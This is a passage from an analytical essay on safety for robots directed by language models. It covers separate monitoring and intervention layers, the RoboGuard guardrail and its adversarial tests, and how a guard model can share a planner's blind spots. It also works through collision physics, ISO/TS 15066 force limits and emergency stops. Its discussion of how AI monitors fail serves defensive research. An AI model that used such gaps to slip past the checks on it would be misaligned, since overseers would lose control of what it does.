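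A developer could try to train one model to handle all three kinds of safety instead of putting those mechanisms outside it. Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves typical behaviour but object that it falls short in untypical cases. Catastrophes are rare in real datasets, so a model gets the least practice with the failures that matter most. Rooms, tasks and expectations also change after training. When the model does get something wrong, there is no separate check to stop the robot from acting on the mistake.

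This last point seems to me the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a model is wrong once in a thousand attempts and nothing checks its output, the robot acts on that error. A better model makes errors less frequent, but the robot still acts on the ones that remain.

Their alternative has two layers. A monitoring layer monitors the outputs of perception, planning and control and estimates the risk. It might compare the main camera with another sensor, have a second model criticise the plan, and calculate whether a movement would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. An intervention layer then acts on these estimates through two gates.

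The *decision gate* checks a plan before the robot carries it out. If the risk is too high, it blocks the plan and requests a new one, or asks the user to clarify. The *action gate* works on the motor commands while the robot is moving. It can stop the robot, adjust its path or replace a command with a nearby safe one. Both are necessary because a sensible plan can become unsafe partway through, for example if somebody bumps the table or an object slips.

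Kim and colleagues set three requirements for this arrangement. Engineers must be able to verify and update each part independently. The parts must work together even though they use different methods. Every command must pass through the layer before it reaches the motors, whatever the model outputs. They also want the layer to share as little as possible with the model it guards, including parameters and training data, because otherwise both may make the same mistakes.

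By this standard, AutoRT had something like both gates, but both were weak. Its task filter did nothing once an attempt began, and its automatic pause responded only to force. Yin and colleagues' limits on joints and workspace are closer to a proper action gate, but their system had no decision gate.

In the paper's main example of how the gates could work together, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop and hold the pan beside the child. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer sets a zone that moves with the child and that the robot may not enter. The zone has a radius of 1 metre because the pan is hot, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it outside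 the zone, so the robot slows down, goes around the zone and puts the pan down farther away.

This appealing example exposes a real weakness of stop buttons and pauses, because stopping isn't always safe. But the robot has to get a lot right. It has to know that the pan is hot, spot the child, predict where the child will go and find a clear place to put the pan. Kim and colleagues call the example an existence proof of a failure that simpler approaches can't address, but it less clearly proves that their own approach would address it.

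### RoboGuard, a layer that exists

RoboGuard, from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, comes fairly close to the decision gate that Kim and colleagues describe. It sits between an LLM that plans and the robot that carries out the plan, and it works in four steps:

1. People write general safety rules in ordinary language before the robot starts work.
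2. A second LLM combines these rules with the robot's current map of its surroundings and reasons about what they mean there. This LLM doesn't see the user's request, so misleading wording in the request can't influence it directly.
3. The second LLM writes its conclusions as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. If the rule is to keep away from hazards and the map shows a spill in the corridor, for example, the formula could be □¬enter(corridor), meaning "at all times, do not enter the corridor".
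4. A conventional program compares the proposed plan with the formulas. If they conflict, it works out a plan that satisfies the formulas and departs from the request as little as possible.

In the tests, the robot carried out unsafe plans 92% of the time without RoboGuard and less than 2.5% of the time with it, and performance on safe plans didn't suffer. The tests assumed that someone was trying to make the planner misbehave, so the 92% doesn't reflect the rate of unsafe plans in ordinary use. The improvement also may not carry over to a robot such as AutoRT's, whose bad proposals come from misreading the scene.

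The division of labour is clever because the last step doesn't involve a language model. The program can check whether a plan satisfies a formula, and it always reaches the same answer. Step 2 is less reliable because the second LLM may fail to connect a rule with something on the map, and the program will then enforce a formula that leaves out the hazard. RoboGuard also checks plans, not movements, so a robot following an approved route can still knock over a lamp.

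The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several other layers that place the check elsewhere. Safety Chip checks proposed actions against rules about time and order, blocks violations and prompts the planner again. RoboSafe generates safety checks and runs them on the proposed action together with the recent history, which should help with hazards that build up over several steps, such as a tap the robot opened earlier. CORE marks regions to avoid in what the robot sees and filters motor commands accordingly, so it is closer to an action gate. Kim and colleagues criticise most existing layers for covering only one kind of safety, and these examples support that criticism.

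### Objections to a separate layer

A filter can only enforce what someone has specified. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that action-level filters need a definition of the unsafe states and a good model of how the robot moves, and that decision-level filters often assume complete safety rules. Nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong in an office kitchen, which was the original reason for wanting a language model with judgement.

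Supporters of a separate layer argue that it is easier to correct. After an accident, engineers can add a rule and test it without retraining the whole system. This is useful for a fleet, because one correction could reach every robot by the next morning. But engineers can only fix a gap in the rules once someone has noticed it, and a robot that looks for novel situations may keep exposing new gaps. RoboGuard addresses this by using broad rules and having an LLM apply them. This requires far fewer rules, but the resulting specification is only as good as the LLM's interpretation of the robot's surroundings.

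The layer also has to perceive the hazard. Huang and colleagues' household robot checked every command and still hit a cabinet, because the model it checked against didn't include the room. Kim and colleagues propose extra sensors to cross-check the main ones. They also suggest that the monitoring layer report its uncertainty as a region in space rather than a single score. If the system knows roughly where a cup is, the action gate can keep the robot out of the whole area where the cup might be and let it move normally elsewhere. I find this convincing for objects that the robot has detected but located badly. An undetected object has no such region, so avoiding it depends on whether the extra sensors work differently enough from the main ones to detect it.

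Delay is a more manageable problem, at least for data collection. A large model may take seconds to work through a plan, but a robot about to pick up a sponge can wait. The delay becomes dangerous once the robot is moving. A robot base travelling at 0.5 metres per second covers a metre during a two-second check. Kim and colleagues propose that the action gate make cautious adjustments, such as slowing the robot down, while the decision gate finishes. This sensibly leaves the urgent work to the faster component, but it makes the robot slower, and the action gate still has to operate without a judgement on whether the task is a bad idea.

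Adding checks also blocks more harmless tasks. If three checks each wrongly block 10% of harmless tasks, independently, together they block 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The paper's remedy is to coordinate the gates, so that the decision gate approves a risky plan only if the action gate can keep the necessary distance. But this makes the gates less independent, and independence was part of the appeal of separating them. An error in the action gate's estimate of what it can do can then also affect which plans the decision gate approves.

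The most serious objection to the proposal is that the decision gate will probably contain a language model itself, because nothing else can currently recognise a hazard like the toy on the stove. Kim and colleagues concede that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, so a second model could miss the same hazards as the first.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let the planner propose something dangerous with probability p, and let the guard approve a proposal it should reject with probability q. For simplicity, suppose that both give a verdict on the same situations. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the probability that both are wrong is

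pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two models each have a made-up error rate of 10%, both will be wrong in 1% of situations when their errors are independent, and in 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second model still removes nearly half of the first one's errors, but multiplying the two rates would underestimate the risk more than fivefold. Kim and colleagues ask for ways to measure this dependence but do not offer one.

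### How far apart the two views are

In practice, each side borrows from the other. Kim and colleagues suggest checking plans against robot constitutions, citing both ASIMOV papers, and Google DeepMind recommends low-level controllers that don't depend on the model. Neither side believes that a force limit can replace an understanding of the kitchen, or that a VLM should be the only safeguard against collisions.

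The two approaches differ over which component should order a stop when only a model can recognise the hazard. With ER 2, the model that plans the task also has to decide when to stop it. If it misjudges the scene, it may plan the wrong action and also fail to stop it. Kim and colleagues would give that decision to a component that didn't make the plan. ER 2 can partly fill this role, since it supervises a separate VLA and can refuse to pass on a task. In a system like AutoRT, though, it would be reviewing tasks it had generated itself.

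Using a different model as the reviewer would be a simple improvement, and its benefit is unusually easy to measure with robots that collect their own data. Every AutoRT episode began with a list of proposals. People could label a sample of them as safe or unsafe and count how often the proposer and the reviewer both misjudge the same proposal. That would give an estimate of ρ for the rooms the sample came from. The rejected proposals could also serve as training data, since Kim and colleagues want planners to learn to stop suggesting what the gates will block. But a planner trained on its reviewer's verdicts would gradually pick up the reviewer's blind spots, so somebody would have to measure the correlation again after each round of training.

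## Does a force-triggered pause protect people and objects?

Google DeepMind and the advocates of a separate safety layer both want a fast, simple control to take over when the arm touches somebody, though they disagree about which component should judge a plan. In AutoRT, that control was the force-triggered pause. Ahn and colleagues don't publish its threshold, so outsiders can't work out how hard one of these robots could press on a hand.

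Based on the physics of contact, a force-triggered pause can limit how hard a robot keeps pressing on someone it has trapped. It usually comes too late to soften the first blow, and it does nothing about hazards that involve little force, such as a blade or hot coffee.

### How a robot detects contact

Engineers can cover an arm in touch-sensitive skin, but Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, consider it more practical to infer contact from the torque (turning force) at the joints. A model of the arm predicts the torque each motor needs to hold up and move its part of the arm. If the measured torque differs from the prediction, something is probably pushing on the arm.

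The cheapest way to measure contact force is through the motor's current, which is roughly proportional to its torque. But the gears between the motor and the arm add friction, which changes with load and temperature and can hide a light touch. A torque sensor on the arm side of the gears avoids most of this problem. Motor current can still work well on some robots. *The Design of Stretch* (Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues, 2021) describes a 23-kilogram home robot with low gear ratios that uses motor current to detect contact when opening drawers. The robot extends its arm until it touches the drawer, lowers the arm until it touches the handle, and pulls.

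Predicting the torque is harder, because the prediction depends on how fast the joints are accelerating. Robots typically measure only the positions of their joints, and calculating acceleration from position amplifies the noise. Haddadin and colleagues recommend a momentum observer, which needs only positions and velocities:

r(t) = K [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − β + r) ds]

Here p is the arm's momentum, τ is the torque from the motors, β covers gravity and the effects of the arm's own motion, and K is a constant that sets how fast the observer responds. The software adds up the momentum that the motors and gravity should have given the arm and subtracts it from the momentum the arm actually has. The difference gives the residual r, which estimates the outside torque on each joint. Because r is also inside the integral, the estimate settles at the right value instead of growing for as long as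 the contact lasts.

If the model of the arm is exact, the residual follows the true outside torque τ_ext according to

dr/dt = K(τ_ext − r)

The robot stops when r exceeds the threshold for any joint. With K = 150 per second, a value from one of the paper's simulations, a sudden outside torque of 10 newton-metres (N·m) raises r above 5 N·m in about 4.6 milliseconds (ln 2 / 150 seconds). Several commercial arms use methods of this kind, and *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) applies them to legged robots.

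Factories can use a simpler method, which is to record the normal torques for a movement and stop the robot whenever its torques differ too much from the recording. Haddadin and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for movements generated on the spot. A robot that keeps finding new tasks therefore needs a good model of its own arm.

### A joint threshold is not a contact-force limit

The torque that a push exerts on a joint is its force multiplied by its lever arm, the perpendicular distance from the joint to the line of the push. A single torque threshold therefore allows very different forces depending on where the contact happens. The 20 N·m threshold below is an illustration, but it falls between the limits of 10 and 30 N·m that a team in Prague used on a real arm.

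| Lever arm | Force at 10 N·m | Force at 20 N·m | Force at 30 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 50 N | 100 N | 150 N |
| 0.4 m | 25 N | 50 N | 75 N |
| 0.8 m | 12.5 N | 25 N | 37.5 N |

A push aimed straight at a joint's axis has no lever arm, so it produces no torque at that joint, however hard it is. It usually produces torque at another joint. But when an arm is almost straight and pushes along its own length, its structure carries most of the load and the joints register very little torque. Contact near the shoulder is also hard to detect, because only the joints between the base and the point of contact respond, and their lever arms are short.

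Two kinds of contact can occur without putting force on the arm's joints. If the driving base hits someone's shin, the arm isn't involved. If the gripper closes on a finger, its jaws push with equal and opposite forces, which cancel out before they reach the arm. AutoRT's scripted policy closed the gripper at a set distance from the object, so a finger in the way would have depended on a limit in the gripper's own motor for protection. This is a concern because, as Kemp and colleagues note, Stretch's gripper can squeeze much harder than the hand-operated grabber they based it on.

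A designer could convert the residuals into an estimate of the contact force and set the threshold on that estimate instead. Haddadin and colleagues show how to do this when a single contact pushes without twisting. The method works best for contacts near the gripper. When the contact is near the base, there are too few joints between it and the base to determine the force.

### The first blow

In a collision, the arm first hits the body in a brief impact and slows down. If the person can't move away, perhaps because their hand is between the gripper and a table, the arm may then keep pressing. A pause helps much more with the pressing than with the impact.

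ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots (robots that work near people without a fence), models the impact as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation:

1. The robot approaches at speed v with mass m_R, the share of its mass that takes part in the impact. The body part has mass m_H and is at rest.
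2. When the spring is most compressed, both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives this speed as m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The kinetic energy lost by that point is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the effective mass of the collision.
4. The spring, which represents the body's soft tissue and has stiffness k, stores this energy. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so the peak force is

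F = v√(μk)

For example, at a speed of 0.5 metres per second, with an effective mass of 4 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 0.5 × √(4 × 25,000), or about 158 N, roughly the weight of a 16-kilogram object. The stiffness is the value for the chest in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The spring reaches full compression after a quarter of an oscillation, (π/2)√(μ/k), or about 20 milliseconds.

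A momentum observer can detect the contact within that time, but the arm is still moving. To stop 4 kilograms moving at 0.5 metres per second within 10 milliseconds, the motors would have to brake with an average force of 200 N, which is more than the force of the blow. This requires a torque of 160 N·m at a joint 0.8 metres away. Real stops can take much longer. The safety settings on one of the arms tested in Prague allowed up to 300 milliseconds.

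Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues reported those tests in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020). They drove two collaborative arms down onto a force gauge that imitated a hand on a table, recording more than 400 impacts per robot at speeds of up to 0.4 metres per second. With the external torque on each joint of a KUKA arm limited to 10 N·m, one of 125 impacts still exceeded 500 N, the most the gauge could reliably measure. The formula predicts no more than about 346 N for that arm, even at the highest speed tested.

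The formula is only a rough guide. Svarny and colleagues found that the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and was highest low down and close to the base. The formula misses some of this variation because the specification lets engineers use half the mass of the arm's moving parts as m_R in every position, although the true value changes with the arm's pose. DGUV also reports that swapping the springs in its measuring device barely changed the measured forces, whereas the formula predicts 73% more force with the spring for a hand than with the one for a chest. DGUV may have been measuring mostly clamping, where the robot's force setting matters more than the stiffness of the tissue.

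In the Prague tests, the other arm, a UR10e, never kept pressing on the gauge after the first peak. This supports the pause, because continued pressing, or clamping, is the part of a collision that stopping can control.

Designers have to limit the force of the first impact in advance, by reducing speed and mass and adding padding. Speed matters most, because the force is proportional to speed but only to the square root of mass and stiffness. In the worked example, halving the speed reduces the force from 158 N to 79 N, while halving the effective mass reduces it only to 112 N. Padding as soft as the chest would also reduce it to 112 N, if it were thick enough not to compress completely.

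### How much force is too much?

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each region of the body. The table lists these limits as DGUV published them, with pressure limits as ranges where a region has several measuring points. The last column shows the formula's result for each region at 0.5 metres per second, using DGUV's stiffness values and an effective mass of 4 kilograms.

| Body region | Pressure limit, clamping (N/cm²) | Force limit, clamping (N) | Force limit, brief impact (N) | Peak force in the worked case (N) |
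|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | No value | 387 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | No value | 274 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 | 224 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 | 187 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 158 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 100 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 | 158 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 | 173 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 | 200 |
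| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 274 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 224 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 | 245 |

The illustrative 274 N blow stays within the force limits for brief impacts below the head, though only just for the hand. That figure applies to a hand that can't move, since a free hand is light and would receive a weaker blow. The blow far exceeds the clamping limits for the head, and the specification allows no impacts there. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, includes the neck in this ban, although DGUV's table gives the neck an impact value.

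DGUV tells designers to arrange the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head. That is feasible at a factory workstation but difficult in an office. According to Kemp and colleagues, a typical seated adult's eyes are 112 to 122 centimetres above the floor. With its optional wrist, Stretch can reach a height of about 130 centimetres. A robot that can work at a kitchen counter can probably also reach the face of someone sitting at a desk.

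The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. They pressed slowly, with a small angular plunger, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The limits are the third quartile of the results. If that term has its usual meaning, about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below the limit. Robots that comply with the limits can therefore still hurt people, although the onset of pain is well short of injury.

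According to DGUV, which commissioned the Mainz study, the force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the point where injuries begin, below the mildest grade on a standard injury scale. Zanella and colleagues attribute these limits to the Mainz study as well, but DGUV was closer to the work and is probably right. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from the literature, which mostly supports multipliers greater than two.

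A brief impact is one that lasts less than half a second. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that. The rules are less clear when an impact is brief but the body part can't move away. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, finds four possible interpretations of that case. The choice affects how fast a robot may move. By the specification's formula, Svarny and colleagues' KUKA arm could approach a hand at 0.32 metres per second under the higher limit but only 0.16 under the lower one.

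According to Zanella and colleagues, the main safety standard for industrial robot systems, ISO 10218-2:2025, now includes the limits unchanged in its Annex M. DGUV and Fraunhofer IFF have since worked out force limits for dynamic contact, as DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* describes, but these evidently didn't change the standard's values.

The 2025 standard also no longer treats a robot alone as collaborative. It applies the term only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with scissors, but it is hard to apply to a robot that chooses its own tasks. DGUV expects the people who install a robot to measure the likely contacts, and lists a change of program among the reasons to repeat the measurements. AutoRT attempted more than 6,650 different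 instructions. Nobody could measure the contacts for each one, so a team would have to measure the worst case and make sure no task could exceed it.

The limits also don't establish what is acceptable in an office or a home. DGUV's guidance covers only industrial robots and explicitly excludes household and service robots. The Mainz participants were healthy adults, but Kemp and colleagues expect home robots to encounter children, older people and pets.

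### What happens after the arm stops

The simplest reaction to a collision is to stop, but Haddadin and colleagues warn that the stopped robot can block or confine the person. If the arm has pinned a hand against a table, stopping keeps the force from rising but doesn't remove it. With a 20 N·m threshold and a lever arm of 0.2 metres, the robot could hold a hand down with almost 100 N indefinitely. That is below the 140 N force limit, but if the contact were a 0.5 cm² edge, the pressure would be nearly 200 N/cm², above the limit for the back of the non-dominant hand.

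DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. However, releasing the brakes could also let a heavy arm sink onto the person.

Instead of holding its position, the robot can back away along the path it came from, or go limp while still supporting its own weight, so that a person can push it aside. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) tested such reactions on a lightweight arm in *Collision Detection and Reaction* and found that they contributed significantly to people's safety. Backing away is riskier in a cluttered kitchen, where the robot may be holding a full cup or have something fragile behind it. Going limp seems the better default for a robot that knows little about its surroundings. Ahn and colleagues say that AutoRT's robots paused, but not whether they held their position or yielded.

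### Choosing the threshold

Haddadin and colleagues describe a simple way to set the threshold. The robot runs through a range of movements without touching anything while engineers record the largest residual on each joint, and they then add a small margin. The margin prevents most false stops, but it also makes the robot miss light contacts and detect soft ones late. A better model of the arm reduces the residuals and allows a lower threshold.

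Picking up unfamiliar objects is a further difficulty because the robot's model doesn't include their weight. A 1-kilogram object held 0.8 metres from the shoulder adds about 8 N·m of torque at that joint, which looks the same as somebody pushing down on the gripper. The robot can update its model after the lift, but the threshold has to be high enough that the lift doesn't trigger a pause.

Many useful tasks also require force. Suppose a fridge door needs a pull of 40 N with a lever arm of 0.8 metres. That puts 32 N·m on the joint, so a robot with a 20 N·m threshold would stop every time it tried to open the door. Raising the threshold to 35 N·m would fix this, but it would also let the arm press on someone with up to 175 N at a lever arm of 0.2 metres, which is over the limit for a trapped hand.

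Engineers can ease this trade-off by separating expected contact from unexpected contact. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) describes how a sensor can measure the force at the gripper so that software can subtract its effect from the residual. The remainder reflects contact elsewhere on the arm, where the task requires none, so the threshold for that contact can be low. This protects someone who bumps into the robot's elbow, but not someone whose hand is between the gripper and the fridge.

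Another option is to filter the signal by how fast it changes. Errors in the model mostly change slowly, while an impact changes the torque abruptly, so keeping only fast changes allows a lower threshold. On its own, though, this filter would miss slow clamping, the hazard a pause handles best. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running fast and slow filters in parallel.

The two kinds of error affect different people. A false stop interrupts data collection, and the team notices immediately. If 1% of AutoRT's 77,000 episodes had ended in false stops, the team would have had 770 interruptions, or three to four a day. A threshold that is too high causes no trouble until somebody gets hurt. Teams therefore have a reason to raise the threshold gradually, which is a good argument for publishing it.

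### Making the arm give way

As well as stopping the arm, engineers can make it softer, which reduces the force of many mistakes a robot makes on unfamiliar tasks. In impedance control, software makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its target position, so the force grows with the arm's distance from the target. Suppose a learned policy misjudges the height of a table and aims 2 centimetres below its surface. The gripper would press down with 40 N at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, but with only 4 N at 200 newtons per metre.

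The right stiffness depends on the task, because an arm soft enough for wiping may be too weak to pull open a stiff drawer. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) uses VLMs to choose the stiffness. Its OmniVIC system retrieves similar earlier cases and gives them to a VLM as examples for predicting suitable settings. CompliantVLA-adaptor adds VLM-guided compliant control to existing VLAs. TacVLA adds touch sensing to the policy itself and gates the touch data according to whether there is contact. Zhang also developed Bresa, in which a fast safety component, trained separately from the task policy, can intervene like a reflex. Zhang reports that the thesis's methods consistently raised task success and reduced unsafe force violations in simulation and on real robots.

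These results suggest that safety and usefulness can improve together, since too much force often spoils the task as well. However, if the VLM mistakes a hand for a cushion, it may choose the wrong stiffness. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, warn that such models still misinterpret limits on force and on where the robot may touch. They favour having the model set targets and stiffness while a separate low-level component enforces hard limits. They want these limits to cover the size of the force, how quickly it rises and how long it lasts, but a single joint threshold doesn't cover all three.

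Softer control does little to reduce the force of the first impact. The formula F = v√(μk) leaves out any push from the motors, so it describes a coasting arm. Softening a stiff controller can remove force the motors would add, but it can't bring the impact much below that of a coasting arm. Capping the arm's energy before contact is more effective. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) derives the robot's speed limit from the energy each body part can absorb, F²/2k. For a hand this is about 0.52 joules, and the arm in the worked case carries 0.5.

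Zhang and colleagues also say progress is slow because recordings of failures and near misses are scarce. Robots that collect their own data could supply more of them. Each force-triggered pause marks an unexpected contact, and the robot already has the camera images and joint readings from the moments before it. A team that kept these episodes and labelled their causes would have useful training data and a record of how often its robots hit things.

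### Hazards that involve little force

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked at a 2016 robot safety conference whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable as a collaborative robot if it is handling a knife. It probably isn't. A 5 N push on a blade with a contact area of 0.01 cm² produces 500 N/cm², which exceeds the specification's highest pressure limit for clamping, 300 N/cm². With a lever arm of 0.8 metres, the same push puts only 4 N·m on the joint, so a 20 N·m threshold would not stop the robot.

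Objects get even less protection than people. A 0.4 kg mug on a smooth table starts to slide at about 1.2 N if the coefficient of friction is 0.3. An arm can push it off the edge with a torque of about 1 N·m, which is less than the torque error in many arm models. If the mug is full of hot coffee, it can burn someone without any dangerous contact force. Dropping a glass involves even less force, since the robot only has to open its gripper.

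The robot can also fall over. Kemp and colleagues model the sideways pull that tips a wheeled robot as F = mgd/h, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the wheel it tips over, and h is the height of the arm. If Stretch's 23 kilograms were centred between wheels 34 centimetres apart, a pull of about 38 N at a height of 1 metre would tip it. Extending the arm reduces the force needed. A robot tugging at a stuck cupboard door could therefore topple well before its pull reached a level that would be unacceptable on a person's hand.

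A tilt sensor can warn that a robot is tipping, and Stretch has one. A heavier robot is more stable, but it hits harder if it drives into someone and does more damage if it falls. The PR2, which Nguyen and Kemp used in 2012, weighs 220 kilograms.

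## Can a person with a stop button act in time?

A force-triggered pause doesn't stop a mug from sliding off a table or a robot from tipping over. In AutoRT, the person on site had to spot those hazards in time and press the emergency stop. Whether that works depends mostly on how fast the hazard develops. A person has plenty of time to stop a robot that is about to leave a tap running. But a gripper 20 centimetres from someone's face and moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, before almost anyone could react. A supervisor watching several robots may also be looking at the wrong one.

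### How an emergency stop works

An e-stop consists of a button and an electrical circuit. In a typical design, current flows through contacts behind the button and holds closed a relay that connects the motors to power. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, so the relay opens and the motors lose power. A cut wire also interrupts the current, so most faults stop the robot instead of disabling the button. Designers usually run two such circuits side by side in case a contact sticks.

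Because this chain doesn't include the robot's main computer, the button still works if the LLM proposes something dangerous, the robot policy outputs nonsense or the computer freezes. The e-stop's main advantage for a robot directed by a language model is that it works without anyone first having to prove anything about the model.

The international standard ISO 13850 sets out how e-stops should behave. For the electrical side it refers designers to IEC 60204-1, according to StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015*. That second standard defines three categories of stop:

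| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The circuit removes power from the motors at once, and brakes or friction stop the robot | Machines that are safe without power |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop, then the circuit removes their power | Machines that would swing or skid if they lost power mid-movement |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop and keep their power | Ordinary pauses during work |

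An e-stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. Category 1 stops the robot more gently but depends on the motor controllers for a moment longer, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power even if the braking fails.

Leuze's *E-Stop*, a sensor manufacturer's guide, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, from an emergency off, which shuts down the energy supply. After an emergency stop, the drives may still have voltage even if the motors have lost power, so a supervisor shouldn't reach into the wiring.

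Once pressed, the button stays engaged until a person deliberately releases it. Releasing it permits a restart but must not cause one, and the instructions must tell people to inspect the machine before they reset it. This is sensible in a factory, but someone supervising five mobile robots has to walk to the stopped robot each time and look at what went wrong while the other four keep running.

A supervisor can avoid part of the walk by carrying a wireless stop. Radio signals can fail, so a well-designed handset continuously sends an "all is well" message, and the robot stops if the message doesn't arrive for a set time. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires this kind of automatic stop for remote-controlled machines. If the time limit is very short, every patch of bad reception in an office stops the robot, but with a limit of half a second,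 a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second can travel another 25 centimetres after the signal disappears.

A supervisor using portable stops can also pick up the wrong one. In an earlier edition of the standard, ISO (1996) warned designers that people could confuse active and inactive controls when a handset can be disconnected. A supervisor with five identical handsets has a similar problem. One button that stops every robot in the room would remove the choice, but it would interrupt five episodes instead of one.

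### Why engineers treat it as a backup

European Union rules require an e-stop to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them." The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 already included this principle and gave the failure of another safeguard as an example of when the backup is needed.

An emergency stop does nothing until a person acts. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a manufacturer's explanation, describes it as a function that people trigger intentionally, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* adds that a single human action must be enough. Unlike a fence, which works even when nobody is paying attention, the button protects people only if somebody sees the danger, understands it and can reach the button. European law therefore calls for manufacturers to design out hazards first, then add protective measures against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left.

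In AutoRT, the stop button was a backup for some hazards, such as the arm pressing hard against a person, because the force-triggered pause would normally act before the supervisor did. For other hazards, the button was the main protection. For example, if the task filter had approved putting a soft toy on a hot stove, only the supervisor could stop the robot. Engineers advise against relying on an emergency stop as the main protection.

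A more basic limit is that stopping the robot doesn't always reduce the risk. ISO 13850 exempts machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't help, and some robot tasks reach a point where the same is true. In the stove example, stopping the robot after it has let go of the toy leaves the toy on the stove. A supervisor in the room can pick it up, which is a good reason to have a person present that has little to do with the button.

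### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping a robot halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose a robot is watering a plant from a kettle, one of the tasks in AutoRT's prompts. If the supervisor presses the button mid-pour, the arm may freeze with the kettle tilted and keep pouring until the kettle is empty. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) makes the same general point about industrial robots and recommends that engineers define an approved way to exit each action, then interrupt the robot at random moments and compare its behavior with the plan.

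Exit plans are hard to provide for a robot that makes up its own tasks, because nobody can write one for each of 6,650 instructions. A team could write plans for a few situations, such as the robot holding a liquid, holding something hot or touching a surface. But the robot would then have to recognise which situation it was in, and the e-stop was supposed to avoid depending on the robot's perception.

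A gripper may also drop what it is holding when the power goes off. European Union regulation requires that a power failure not cause a machine to drop a held piece, and designers can meet this requirement with a spring or a gear that keeps the jaws closed. But a gripper that stays shut without power can also trap a finger, so the regulation requires an e-stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, such as opening a clamp. On a kitchen robot, whether the e-stop should open the gripper depends on whether it is holding a glass or has trapped a hand.

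This problem is worst for robots with legs because they need power to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the Journal that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you." An 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 630 joules. A hand can absorb roughly half a joule before the force exceeds the limit for a brief impact. Even if only a small part of the robot's energy reached a person, the fall could be much more dangerous than most things its arm might do.

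Manufacturers have proposed two remedies. The German company Neura Robotics says that when its 80-kilogram humanoid detects a fault, it tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, folds down on the spot. This resembles a category 1 stop because the robot needs working motors until it is down, so it won't help if the fault is in the power supply. The American company Dexmate instead puts the battery and electronics in a heavy wheeled base. AutoRT's robots also had wheeled bases, so in this respect the older design was easier to stop safely. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a standard on humanoid stability by mid-2028.

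### How far the robot travels first

Suppose a mobile manipulator is driving at 0.5 metres per second, well below walking pace, when somebody kneels in its path. The supervisor has to notice, decide that the situation is dangerous and press the button, and the signal has to reach the brakes. If all this takes 1.5 seconds, the robot covers 0.75 metres at full speed. Braking at 1 metre per second squared then adds 0.125 metres. In general, the stopping distance is

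d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the total delay and a is the deceleration. For this robot the total is 0.875 metres.

| Speed | Delay of 0.2 s | Delay of 1.5 s | Delay of 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.41 m | 0.78 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.88 m | 1.63 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.70 m | 2.00 m | 3.50 m |

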